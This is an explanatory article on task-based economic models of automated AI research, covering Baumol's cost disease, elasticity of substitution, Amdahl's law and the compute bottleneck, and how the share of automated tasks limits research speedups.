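# Task-based models of automated AI research and the compute bottleneck

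## AI research as a set of tasks

Task-based models of AI research are economic models that divide the work of improving AI systems into separate tasks, some of which AI systems can do themselves. Economists first built models of this kind for factories and whole economies, and later applied them to research. The models are relevant to AI because AI companies now use their own systems to build the next ones. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes AI systems as increasingly integral to the research pipeline at the leading companies.

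Task-based models are meant to estimate how much faster research goes when AI speeds up only part of it. Suppose an AI system writes in ten minutes a program that used to take a person three days. This saves the project almost three days, but it doesn't shorten the two weeks of computer time the project also needs to train and test AI models.

### One project from idea to result

Large language models learn from text that companies collect from the web, and a lot of that text turns up more than once. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, counts removing the duplicates among the easy gains that the field has already used up. Suppose nobody had tried it yet. A team would have to get through roughly these steps:

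| Research task | In the duplicate-text project | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| Studying other work | Reading what earlier papers found about repeated text | People or AI models |
| Choosing an idea | Guessing that a model learns little from the fifth copy of a page | People or AI models |
| Designing the experiment | Planning two small models, one trained on the raw text and one on the cleaned text, and a test for both | People or AI models |
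| Writing code | Programming the filter that finds duplicates, and the training script | People or AI models |
| Running the experiment | Training and testing both models | Computers, while a person or an AI model keeps watch |
| Analysing the results | Comparing the scores and checking that the gap is more than noise | People or AI models |
| Communicating | Writing it up and persuading colleagues to clean the data for the next big model | People or AI models |

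Most of this list comes from researchers' own accounts. Researchers interviewed for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, published in 2024 by the research institute Epoch AI, described work that fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communication, and studying other work. Writing code has its own row because all the participants expected engineering work to drive automation over the following five years.

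Six of the seven rows are cognitive tasks, meaning that a person or an AI does them by thinking, writing or coding. Running the experiment is a compute-bound task, meaning that the available computer time determines how long it takes or how much it produces. The two kinds are less cleanly separated than they look in the table, because running experiments also involves cognitive work. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks AI research into six categories and more than sixty tasks, modeled on O*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs. Its category for running things includes monitoring training runs for problems and keeping large computer clusters working. Those are cognitive tasks, and an AI could take them over without making a healthy run any shorter. Epoch AI also concedes that future AI systems may make progress in ways that look nothing like human research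 today, which a list of human work steps would not capture. The same concern applies to every model that starts from such a list.

Automated AI research uses compute in two ways. Inference compute runs the trained AI model that reads, plans or codes, while experiment compute is used to train and test trial models. The final training run of a model that a company releases counts as neither. Experiment compute is hard to do without because finding better algorithms often takes compute-intensive experiments, according to Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), which draws on interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies. Papers differ in how they use the word "compute". In Tadepalli's model it means only inference compute, and the paper warns that the model therefore cannot describe a bottleneck in experiments.

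The automated share, α, is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. Its value depends on how the tasks are weighted. Epoch AI found in its interviews that creating hypotheses and planning research are vital but seem to take relatively little of a project's time. These tasks therefore count for little when weighted by hours, but for much more when weighted by how much the outcome depends on them.

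### Baumol's cost disease

The models build on reasoning from the 1960s, when the economist William Baumol explained why the part of an economy that never gets more efficient takes up a growing share of spending. Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease* recounts the example that he and William Bowen made famous, a string quartet. Playing Beethoven for a live audience still takes four musicians and as much time as it did two centuries ago. The musicians' wages have still risen, because a cellist who could earn far more elsewhere might otherwise leave.

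Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, modelled an economy with two sectors. Output per hour of work is constant in one and grows at a steady rate in the other. Labour is the only cost, and wages in both sectors rise with productivity in the growing one. If productivity there grows 2% a year, a factory can pay its workers 2% more each year without raising the cost of each product, because they make 2% more. A quartet that gives the same raise plays no more concerts than before, so the cost of each concert rises 2% a year without limit.

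Over long periods the gap gets very large. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, quoted on the site Quotables (2019), put the cost of performing one Beethoven quartet in 2010 at 23 times its cost in 1826, measured in the other goods people gave up for it. They think "disease" is the wrong word because the cost rose as society got much better at making everything else, not because anything went wrong with the music.

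The factory's share of total cost depends on how people respond to the rising price of concerts. If they buy fewer, spending on concerts and factory goods can stay in balance while live music dwindles, a case Baumol works through. The case that carries over to research is the one in which people keep wanting concerts and factory goods in the same proportion, so hours of work have to move from the factory to the concert hall. If each starts with half of all hours and the factory's productivity grows 2% a year, Baumol's formulas put the factory's share of hours, and so of cost, at 27% after fifty years and 12% after a hundred. By then each factory worker produces about seven times as much as at the start, but growth of total output has fallen from 1% a year to about a quarter of a percent.

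This is the Baumol effect, in which a sector that becomes more productive shrinks as a share of total cost, while a sector that doesn't improve ends up limiting overall growth. If coding is like the factory and experiments are like the quartet, cheap code would leave most of a research budget going to experiments. The analogy is loose because computers, unlike cellists, get faster. Baumol himself called the difference between his sectors a matter of degree, and noted that jet aircraft had made travelling lecturers more productive.

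### From factories to ideas

Two sectors are a crude picture of an economy, so later economists replaced them with a range of tasks that machines take over one at a time. Joseph Zeira's *Workers, machines, and economic growth* (1998) modelled inventions that save labour but require more capital, meaning machines and equipment. In the simplest version of his model, people do each task until someone invents a machine for it, and after that a unit of capital can do it instead. The model predicts that economic growth and the share of income that goes to the owners of capital should both rise as automation spreads, but both held roughly steady in the United States for most of the twentieth century. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in work that circulated in 2016 and appeared in a journal in 2018, suggested that this may be because inventors create new tasks about as fast as they automate old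 ones.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) uses Baumol's cost disease to model automation in an economy where no task can easily substitute for another. As automated tasks get cheaper, they shrink as a share of the economy, and output comes to depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". The paper applies the same model to research. Machines do a fraction of the research tasks, and the combined output of all the tasks sets the rate at which new ideas arrive. Its examples of research tasks that technology had already changed include typing papers, fetching data from libraries, solving mathematical problems and sequencing genomes. The tasks that remain with people can be enough to prevent explosive growth.

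In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call tasks that lag behind the others "weak links". Even if the output of some tasks is infinite, total output remains finite as long as any measurable share of tasks lags behind.

Older growth models added up all research effort into one number, without dividing it into tasks. Tadepalli objects that this leads to the absurd conclusion that some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. A task model avoids this problem because people who cannot do a task add nothing to it, however many there are.

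### Complements and the elasticity of substitution

The argument so far depends on how easily one task can substitute for another. Two tasks are complements when more of one helps little without more of the other, as with code and the computer time to run it. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures substitutability as the percentage by which a team shifts its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If experiments become 10% more expensive relative to coding, and the team responds by running about 5% fewer experiments per unit of coding, σ is about 0.5. At σ = 0 the team does not change its mix at all, just as a carmaker buys four wheels per car whatever wheels cost. Inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

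A CES function (the letters stand for constant elasticity of substitution) is a formula that combines inputs while keeping σ the same everywhere. For two inputs of equal weight, thinking T and experiments E, it reads

R = (½·T^θ + ½·E^θ)^(1/θ)

where R is research output and θ is another way of writing σ. Measure everything against today's level, so that T, E and R all start at 1. Now let AI multiply the thinking by ten while experiments stay as they are, and take θ = −1. Then T^θ is 0.1, E^θ is 1, their average is 0.55, and R is 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Ten times the thinking gives less than twice the research.

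The papers use different symbols for the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Tadepalli writes σ, as do Charles Jones and Tonetti, while Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, write ε. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, instead uses the parameter θ = (σ−1)/σ, which means σ = 1/(1−θ). Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones call this parameter ρ, as do Trammell and Korinek.

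The last two columns of the next table use the two-input formula with experiments fixed at 1. The figure of 900 comes from Forethought's interviews about a scenario where 30 digital copies replace each employee and every copy thinks 30 times as fast as a human.

| θ (or ρ) | σ | What the formula becomes | Research output with 10 times the thinking | Research output with 900 times the thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
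| 0 | 1 | Geometric mean | 3.2 | 30 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | Between geometric and harmonic mean | 2.8 | 10 |
| −1 | 0.5 | Harmonic mean | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| −∞ | 0 | Minimum, so the scarcer input decides | 1 | 1 |

Lowering σ from 1 to 0.83 barely changes the result with ten times the thinking, but cuts it by two thirds with 900 times the thinking. A modest error in σ therefore matters little in a forecast about today's AI tools but a lot in one about a company full of digital researchers. The equal weights are arbitrary, and other weights would change every number except those in the bottom row.

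The Baumol effect follows from the same mathematics. Jones derives how a research team with a fixed budget should divide its money between people and machines. If machines do half of the tasks and are at first as cost-effective as people, they take half of the budget. If they then become ten times as cost-effective, Jones's formula implies that their share stays at one half if σ is 1, falls to 24% if σ is 0.5, and falls to 9% if σ is 0.

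All of these models estimate research speed, the rate of algorithmic progress relative to a stated baseline, so 2x means twice the progress in the same time. In Jones's framework, how much AI speeds up research as a whole depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how good it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold the rest back. The row for θ = −1 also covers the simplest case, in which two steps of equal length follow one another. If one step becomes ten times faster, the pair finishes 1.8 times as fast, a result known in computer engineering as Amdahl's law.

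## Steps in sequence and the limit set by the slowest

Amdahl's law treats a project as a chain of steps, in which nobody starts a step before finishing the previous one. The project then lasts as long as all its steps put together. Suppose step i takes a share fᵢ of the original time, and AI makes that step sᵢ times faster. The step now takes fᵢ/sᵢ of the original time. Adding up all the steps gives the new length of the project as a fraction of the old one, and the speedup is one divided by that fraction:

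speedup = 1 / Σ(fᵢ/sᵢ)

If AI speeds up only one step, which takes a share f of the project's time, by a factor of s, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1/((1−f) + f/s). As s grows, f/s shrinks towards zero and the overall speedup approaches its ceiling of 1/(1−f). If coding takes half of a project's time, even instant coding only makes the project twice as fast.

Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, used this argument against building faster computers by linking many processors. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were housekeeping, which apparently had to run in sequence. He thought engineers might halve this overhead but were unlikely to cut it to a third, so extra processors could make a computer at most five to seven times as fast. His paper contains no equations, but he concluded that effort spent on parallel speed is wasted unless sequential speed rises by nearly as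 much.

### A project in four steps

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A project takes 100 days, and AI tools speed up every step except running the experiments.

| Step | Days before AI | Speedup of the step | Days after AI | Share of time after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 10 | 1.5x | 6.7 | 12% |
| Coding | 35 | 10x | 3.5 | 6% |
| Running experiments | 40 | 1x | 40 | 73% |
| Analysis | 15 | 3x | 5 | 9% |
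| Whole project | 100 | 1.8x | 55.2 | 100% |

The project finishes about 1.8 times as fast. The experiments still take 40 days, but they now fill 73% of the time instead of 40%. If the other three steps took no time, the project would still last 40 days, so the maximum speedup is 2.5x.

Making coding another ten times faster would save about three days and raise the speedup from 1.8x to 1.9x. Running the experiments twice as fast would save 20 days and raise it to 2.8x. Doubling the speed of the ideas step would save slightly more time than the extra tenfold gain in coding, because that step now takes about twice as long as coding.

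The result also depends on what counts as a step. The 10x speedup for coding assumes that people also review the AI's code ten times faster. Suppose review took 10 of the original 35 coding days and doesn't get any faster. Coding then takes 12.5 days, so it is 2.8x faster instead of 10x, and the whole project is only 1.6x faster.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that human code review became a new bottleneck as more code moved through the company, and calls this a signature of Amdahl's law. By then, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. Review is a cognitive task, so AI can take over some of it. Anthropic now runs an automated reviewer, which it estimates would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

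### Working on something else during the run

In the chain, researchers sit idle for the 40 days in which their models train. In practice, researchers and AI agents can start on another project while they wait. Latency, the time from starting a run to getting its result, matters to researchers with only one project. If they have plenty of other work, the limit becomes throughput, the number of runs the computers finish in a given period.

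In the four-step project, running the experiments takes 40 days on a machine both before and after AI. The other tasks take 60 days of a researcher's attention before AI and about 15 days after. A researcher who keeps several projects going therefore finishes one every 60 days before AI, when attention is the limit, and one every 40 days after, when the machine is.

| How the team works | Days per finished project before AI | After AI | Speedup |
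|---|---|---|---|
| One project at a time, one machine per researcher | 100 | 55 | 1.8x |
| Several projects at once, one machine per researcher | 60 | 40 | 1.5x |
| Several projects at once, two researchers per machine | 80 | 80 | 1.0x |
| Several projects at once, as many machines as anyone wants | 60 | 15 | 4.0x |

The same AI tools give anything from no speedup to a fourfold one, depending on how much machine time is free. The 1.8x speedup from the chain is possible only because the machine had idle time. It used to run for 40 days out of every 100 and now runs for 40 out of every 55. Where two researchers share a machine, it was already busy all the time, so faster coding produces no extra results. Forethought's interviewees expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck if AI did all the thinking, which would put an AI company closer to the shared-machine case than to the case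 with unlimited machines.

In *Between Spark and Silicon*, an essay on using AI to design computer chips, Wang (2026) explains that a testing queue keeps growing when the arrival rate of new candidates, multiplied by the average machine time each needs and divided by the number of machines, is above 1. A researcher with AI tools can prepare a project every 15 days, but each needs 40 days on the machine, so the result is about 2.6. The team therefore has to drop roughly five of every eight projects before they reach the machine. With faster coding, the problem becomes choosing which projects to run. Wang warns that easily produced candidates can even reduce the number of finished, accepted changes by clogging up the resource-intensive checks.

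### Experiments that depend on earlier results

Juggling projects works because they are independent of each other, but experiments within a project often aren't. In the duplicate-text project, a team could test five definitions of "duplicate" at the same time, since no run depends on another's result. But it can't design a larger confirming run until it knows which definition worked best, or whether any of them helped. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the long time it takes to learn whether a change really improved a model among the real-world bottlenecks in AI research.

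Suppose the 40 days of experiments are four ten-day runs, each planned around the result of the last. Extra machines let the team run more projects, but they don't make this one finish sooner, so its ceiling stays at 2.5x. If the team can do the runs two at a time, the experiments take 20 days and the ceiling rises to 5x. No project can finish sooner than its longest chain of dependent steps, called the critical path, and no team can finish more runs than it has machine time for. Both limits affect research speed, but extra compute relaxes only the second.

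Researchers can save some time by using more compute to run follow-up experiments before they know which they'll need. If each result could point to three different next experiments, running four rounds at once takes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 runs instead of four. That uses ten times the compute to finish in a quarter of the time, and a fifth round would bring the total to 121 runs. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers the extreme case of trying every possible model and keeping the best. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, too many to try.

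Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, calls this property of experiments "serial depth". Some computations inside a single training run also have to wait for earlier ones. More compute lets a company run more streams of experiments side by side, but only something like faster chips shortens each stream. He adds that the thinking has a similar limit, because a million AI researchers are only useful if they can avoid repeating one another's work and combine what they find.

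### Applications to science and AI research

Outside AI, writers have mostly used Amdahl's law to lower expectations. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, supposes that AI could help with perhaps 30% of what holds up progress in commercial aviation, where companies still have to build prototypes, run thousands of hours of physical tests and convince regulators. Perfect AI would then speed up progress by about 1.4x. He admits that the analysis is simplistic and that some effects may compound, but rules out anything like 10x. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, makes the same calculation for biomedical research. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, doing both 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. The slow parts include breeding mice to the right genotype and waiting 12 to 18 months for a grant.

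Blekhman's best example is a startup called Capable, which says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six modules in its platform is for AI drug design. Much of the time saved came from building its own animal facility, getting protocols approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby.

None of these authors measured the time shares. Duraisamy's 30% is a guess, and Blekhman's 5% is hypothetical. So is the 20% share for writing chip designs that Wang uses to show how making one step 20x faster makes the project 1.235x faster. Their conclusion that the speedup has a limit is solid, but their figures for that limit are only as reliable as the assumed shares.

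*AI 2027*, a forecast published in 2025, estimates that AI will multiply the speed of AI research by 5 once it can do all the coding, by 25 once it outperforms the best human researchers, and by up to 2,000 once it is superintelligent. Newman (2025), in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, objects that speedups this large require nearly every activity to speed up. By Amdahl's formula, a 250x speedup requires that the steps AI doesn't speed up take less than 0.4% of the original time, and a 2,000x speedup requires less than 0.05%. He doubts that AI will speed up research so evenly, since the work includes collecting data, designing tests and managing training runs as well as coding.

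Newman withdrew this form of the objection in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, explaining that he had misread the milestones. Each milestone requires an AI to be good enough at every relevant task, including the one it does worst, so an AI that reaches it leaves no slow cognitive task behind. This requirement makes the milestones harder to reach, and the fixed supply of compute could still limit progress. He now asks whether better judgement about which experiments to run could get far more out of the same computers.

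*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* estimates how much automation would speed up AI research by comparing imaginary companies. SlowCorp has a fiftieth of NormalCorp's working time in sequence, a fifth of its parallel labour, and worse researchers. The post guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of the time or less. AutomatedCorp has a similar advantage over NormalCorp, with 50 times as much time in sequence, 50 times as many staff and only world-class researchers. The post therefore concludes that AutomatedCorp should be at least 10 times faster than NormalCorp, and probably about 20 times.

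The weak point in this argument is inferring the effect of a speedup from the effect of a slowdown. Under Amdahl's law, slowing one step can lengthen a project far more than speeding it up can shorten it. If coding in the four-step project became ten times slower, the project would take 415 days, more than four times as long. If only coding became ten times faster, the project would take 68.5 days, a speedup of about 1.5x. *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, an online exchange about AI 2027, makes the same point with the remark that "a chain can't be as strong as its strongest link". A commenter who put a similar thought experiment to Newman accepted that the effects might not be symmetric, but doubted that the difference was large.

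### When the recipe changes

The main objection to this reasoning is that researchers reorganise when a step becomes much faster, so the time shares from the old way of working are a poor guide to the new one. Computer scientists had this argument decades ago. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) describes three physics programs at Sandia National Laboratories in which sequential work made up 0.4% to 0.8% of the time. On a machine with 1,024 processors, Amdahl's formula gives speedups of roughly 110x to 200x for such programs. Gustafson's team got between 1,016x and 1,021x using a measure that lets the problem grow with the machine. They used this measure because people with a bigger machine usually run a more detailed simulation in about the same time, so the parallel work grows while the sequential work stays about the same.

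A research team could do the same. If it kept dividing its 100 days as before, it would get 1.5 times as much thinking about ideas, ten times as much code, three times as much analysis and the same number of experiments. Weighted by days, that is 4.5 times as much work. But ten times as much code wouldn't be ten times as useful without more experiments to use it in, so 4.5 overstates the gain. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats the unfamiliar part of a job as the step that AI agents can't speed up. It allows for Gustafson's kind of gain only on routine work, so more agents solve more routine problems in the same time but don't make exploration faster.

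Faster coding is worth more if the extra code can shorten the slow step. Suppose the team writes twice as much code per project and uses the extra code to make its training runs twice as fast. The project now takes 6.7 days for ideas, 7 for coding, 20 for experiments and 5 for analysis, or about 39 days in total. That is a 2.6x speedup, which is above the "ceiling" of 2.5x. AI is getting good at speeding up training code. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. By April 2026, its best model made the code about 52 times faster on average, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Anthropic warns against reading this as a real-world training speedup, since the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is.

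If running experiments takes half of researchers' time and never gets faster, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 2x. AI 2027 replies that an AI that picked much better experiments could still more than double progress. This is right as far as it goes, because Amdahl's law measures only how fast a project finishes, not how much anyone learns from it. Newman answers that some bottlenecks are harder to compensate for, and some history supports him. Jones points out that his computer takes a minute to do a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy hasn't advanced anything like that much faster. Amdahl gave a similar warning about old bottlenecks in computers, "If it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks", although he added that engineers had overcome them one after another.

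Later models include some of this flexibility. In Jones's model, a team reallocates its budget whenever a task gets cheaper. Suppose machines take a third of the budget, σ is 0.5, and machine work then becomes free. The team can spend its whole budget on people, which buys 1.5 times as much human work. If the mix of human and machine work were fixed, the speedup would be 1.5x, the same as Amdahl's formula gives for a step with a one-third share. But Jones's team also uses far more machine work per hour of human work, which raises the speedup to 2.25x. The speedup is still limited, but the limit is higher than Amdahl's.

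Tadepalli lets the set of human-only tasks shrink as AI becomes more capable. If it shrinks too slowly while AI gets much more productive at everything else, those tasks eventually set the pace of research through the Baumol effect. Trammell instead lets the limit on parallel work rise as people or AI systems find better ways to divide research and combine the results. He proposes measuring that limit by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and finding the point where extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

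## How the share of automated tasks maps to research speed

Amdahl's law needs a separate speedup for every step of a project. Tadepalli uses a coarser input, the share α of research tasks that AI can do. He calculates a company's research output from α, the number of human researchers L, who can do every task, the amount of AI labour X, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks σ, which he keeps below 1.

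X measures AI labour in researcher-equivalents. If X is 10, the company's inference compute does as much work as ten human researchers on the tasks AI can do. X rises when the company adds inference compute or when its models get more done with the same compute. The examples below set L, the whole human staff, to 1, so X = 10 there means AI labour equivalent to ten times the staff.

### Spreading people and AI over the tasks

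Research tasks are arranged on a line from 0 to 1, sorted so that AI can do every task to the left of α. Without AI, researchers would divide their time evenly across the tasks, so α is the share of their time that used to go to tasks AI can now do. Research output R is given by the same kind of CES formula as before, but it averages the work over all tasks on the line instead of over two inputs.

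Because the tasks are complements, an extra hour helps more on a neglected task than on a well-staffed one. The company therefore does best if it spreads its AI labour evenly over the tasks AI can do, and its people evenly over the rest. Each AI task gets X/α of work and each human task gets L/(1−α). With θ = (σ−1)/σ, research output is

R = [α·(X/α)^θ + (1−α)·(L/(1−α))^θ]^(1/θ)

Collecting the powers of α and of 1−α turns this into the form in Tadepalli's paper:

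R = [α^(1/σ)·X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

It looks worse than it is. When σ is 0.5, it reduces to

R = 1 / (α²/X + (1−α)²/L)

If L = 1, X = 10 and α = 0.5, the AI term is 0.25/10, or 0.025, and the human term is 0.25. They add up to 0.275, so R is 3.6, meaning the company does 3.6 times as much research as its staff would alone. The human term makes up more than nine tenths of the sum, so extra AI labour would help very little.

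The formula holds only while each AI task gets at least as much work as each human task, which requires α to be at most X/(L+X). Past that threshold, AI labour alone would give each AI task less work than each human task gets. People therefore also work on tasks AI can do, until every task gets the same amount of work and R equals L + X. With X = 10, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. If AI could do 95% of the tasks, 45% of the staff would work on tasks AI can also do, and R would be 11, the same as at 91%, so raising R further would take more AI labour.

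How much this matters depends on how plentiful AI labour is. The threshold is 99.9% for a company with X = 900, the figure from Forethought's scenario of many fast digital copies. It is 50% for a company whose inference compute does only as much work as its staff, and automating the other half of the tasks wouldn't speed up its research.

### The ceiling

Now let AI labour become unlimited. θ is negative when tasks are complements, so the AI term shrinks to zero as X grows. What remains is the ceiling:

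R = L·(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

The ceiling is finite because the company has a fixed number of people to do the remaining tasks. It is higher than L for two reasons. First, people who used to do the automated tasks move to the remaining ones, so each of those gets 1/(1−α) times as much work as before, or ten times as much at α = 0.9. Second, the unlimited supply of automated work partly makes up for the shortage of human work, which multiplies output by a further (1−α)^(−σ/(1−σ)). At σ = 0 this second factor is 1, so the whole gain comes from moving people. At σ = 0.5 and α = 0.9 it is 10, which raises the ceiling to 100 times L.

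In the San Francisco Fed talk transcript *AI in Research & Development* (2026), the economist Benjamin Jones describes the crowding of people into fewer tasks as leverage on scarce labour. Machines do the other tasks, and people get more done on each task they still do.

The next table gives the ceiling as a multiple of what the staff could do without AI.

| Automated share α | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
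|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 370 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10,000 | 134,000 |

Tadepalli uses a baseline of 0.61, taken from an Epoch AI model of automation, but allows for anything from 0 to 0.83. The choice matters much less when AI can do half of the tasks than when it can do 99%, where the ceiling differs by a factor of more than a thousand between the first and last columns. The figure of 134,000 is what the formula gives for a company with unlimited AI labour and no other constraints. It shouldn't be read as a forecast, because a real company would run into another constraint long before reaching it.

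### Why the last tasks matter most

Each halving of the human share of tasks multiplies the ceiling by the same factor, which is 2 at σ = 0, 4 at σ = 0.5 and 5.9 at σ = 0.61. Going from 90% to 95% automation therefore multiplies the ceiling by as much as going from 0% to 50%. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling rises from 1 with no automation to 4 at 50%, 100 at 90% and 10,000 at 99%.

A company only gets near its ceiling if it has enough AI labour, though. With σ = 0.5 and L = 1, research output is:

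| AI labour X | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 55 | 101 |
| 900 | 4.0 | 92 | 841 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |

When AI can do half of the tasks, ten times as much AI labour raises output only from 3.6 to 4.0, and further increases add almost nothing. When AI can do 90% of them, the same increase raises output fivefold. In the top row, where AI labour is equivalent to only ten times the staff, raising the automated share from 90% to 99% gains nothing because there isn't enough AI labour to cover the extra tasks. Automating the last tasks therefore matters most to a company that already has far more AI labour than it can use.

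*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) draws a similar conclusion about the whole economy. Faster growth requires automating the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains. Small errors in the predicted share of automated tasks can also cause large errors in growth forecasts. At σ = 0.5, predicting 90% automation when the actual share is 95% underestimates the ceiling by a factor of four, and few people would claim to know the share to within five points.

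Human checking lowers the ceiling substantially for the same reason. Suppose AI does 90% of the work, but people check everything it does, and checking takes a tenth of the time that doing the work used to take. People then spend 19% as much time as they did before, so the effective α is 0.81, and the ceiling at σ = 0.5 falls from 100 to 28.

The San Francisco Fed talk gives a reason to expect this sort of leftover work. An exam score averages over the answers, so 98% is excellent, but a rocket with 2% of its parts faulty may not fly. Benjamin Jones argues that an AI's mistakes can be damaging in research too, especially when they fall outside the user's expertise and are hard to spot. AI systems that could reliably check their own work would reduce the share of work left to humans, and by the arithmetic above this could speed up research more than making them better at the work itself.

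### What the ceiling takes for granted

Research speed may rise by less than research output, which R measures. In Tadepalli's model, the rate of progress depends on R raised to a power λ between 0 and 1, because researchers working side by side partly duplicate each other's work. The company with 55 times the research output would make progress 55 times as fast if λ were 1, but only about 7.4 times as fast if λ were 0.5, and the ceiling of 100 would then become 10. Tadepalli gives no separate value for λ because his data only determine it in combination with other parameters. These speedups apply at a given state of the technology, and a company wouldn't necessarily sustain them, because ideas get harder to find as the field advances.

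The assumption that displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks is also strong. Both Tadepalli and Benjamin Jones treat people as equally good at every task, so a programmer whose job AI has taken over can choose research directions instead. Some programmers could do this, but Tadepalli's own objection to older growth models was that a crowd of students can't replace Alec Radford, and the same applies to a crowd of former programmers. If nobody could switch, each remaining task would get only as much human work as before. The ceiling on the speedup at α = 0.9 and σ = 0.5 would then be 10 instead of 100, and at σ = 0 there would be no speedup.

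The actual speedup presumably lies between these cases, depending on which tasks AI leaves to people. It would be near the low end if the remaining tasks were judgements that only a few senior researchers can make. It would be lower still if they were experiments, because adding people doesn't make a training run faster.

Another assumption is that the list of tasks stays the same. According to Benjamin Jones, the economist Bronwyn Hall argued in discussing his paper that computers have transformed important tasks in particle physics, yet the share of important research tasks done by people has remained high, and that new tools may create new human tasks. If supervising thousands of AI agents becomes a task of its own, α could stall or fall even as AI systems keep improving.

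Jones and Tonetti deliberately keep their list of tasks fixed. They treat a new invention as a better way of doing an old task, as when a farmer goes from tilling by hand to using an ox and then a tractor. When tasks are complements, adding a new task could easily lower output, since it is one more task that has to be done well.

### Working from what a team spends

Nobody can observe α directly, but a research team knows how much it spends on people and on machines. Benjamin Jones bases his model on these spending shares. In the model, a team has a fixed budget and takes prices as given. People can do every task, and machines can do some of them.

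Let s be the share of the budget that goes to machines, and suppose the machines become m times as productive at the tasks they already do. If the team kept its mix of human and machine work the same, a given amount of research would cost s/m + (1−s) of what it used to. Allowing for the team's shift towards the cheaper work, the speedup is

speedup = [s·m^(−(1−σ)) + (1−s)]^(−1/(1−σ))

Jones writes the exponent in terms of θ, and θ/(θ−1) equals 1−σ. A small improvement in the machines raises research speed by s times as much, where s is the machines' share of the budget. If that share is a third, making the machines 1% better speeds up research by about a third of a percent. The gain shrinks as the machines improve, because their share of the budget falls. With σ = 0.5, a tenfold improvement cuts the share to 14%, so a further 1% improvement speeds up research by about 0.14%, less than half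 the earlier gain.

Now suppose machines also take over some of the tasks people used to do, so that people keep only a fraction h of them. The human part of the cost falls to h·(1−s). If the machines are infinitely good, their part disappears and the highest possible speedup is

speedup = [h·(1−s)]^(−1/(1−σ))

If the team starts with no machines at all, s is 0 and h is 1−α, and this is the same ceiling as Tadepalli's.

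Jones mostly uses θ = −1, which means σ = 0.5, and a machine share of a third. Infinitely good machines that take over no new tasks give a 2.25x speedup, as in the earlier example. If they also take over 25% of the human tasks, the limit is (0.75 × 2/3)^(−2), or 4x, and if they take over 90%, it is 225x. Jones defines transformative AI as a tenfold speedup, comparable to the jump in growth that came with the Industrial Revolution. With these parameters, that requires AI to take over about 53% of the human tasks, even if the machines are infinitely good.

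Jones applies this to a scenario by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who imagined millions of AI geniuses in a data centre, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Jones concludes that if more than half of human research tasks can't be done on a computer, even this would speed up research less than tenfold.

The figure of one half depends heavily on σ. Jones also considers θ = −1/2, where σ is about 0.67 and, by the formula, AI would have to take over only 30% of the human tasks. At σ = 0 it would have to take over 85%. The starting share of a third comes from American and OECD statistics on all R&D, not AI research specifically. Those statistics put labour at around two thirds of spending, and much of the remaining third pays for buildings and materials. If AI could replace only half of those non-labour inputs, infinitely good AI would speed up research by 1.44x instead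 of 2.25x.

Jones's team uses the money it saves on machines to hire more people, whereas Tadepalli's company has a fixed staff. Without the extra hiring, Jones's limits of 2.25x and 225x fall to 1.5x and 150x, and a tenfold speedup would require AI to take over about 61% of the human tasks. Because top AI researchers are scarce, a fixed staff seems more realistic for a forecast about the next year or two.

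### More tasks, or the same tasks better

Task-based models distinguish between an AI learning to do something new and getting better at something it could already do, though everyday speech calls both becoming "more capable". Tadepalli counts only the first as capability, which raises α. If an AI writes better code with the same amount of compute, he counts that as efficiency, which raises X. He therefore treats an AI that does a task very well as equivalent to one that does it adequately with less compute.

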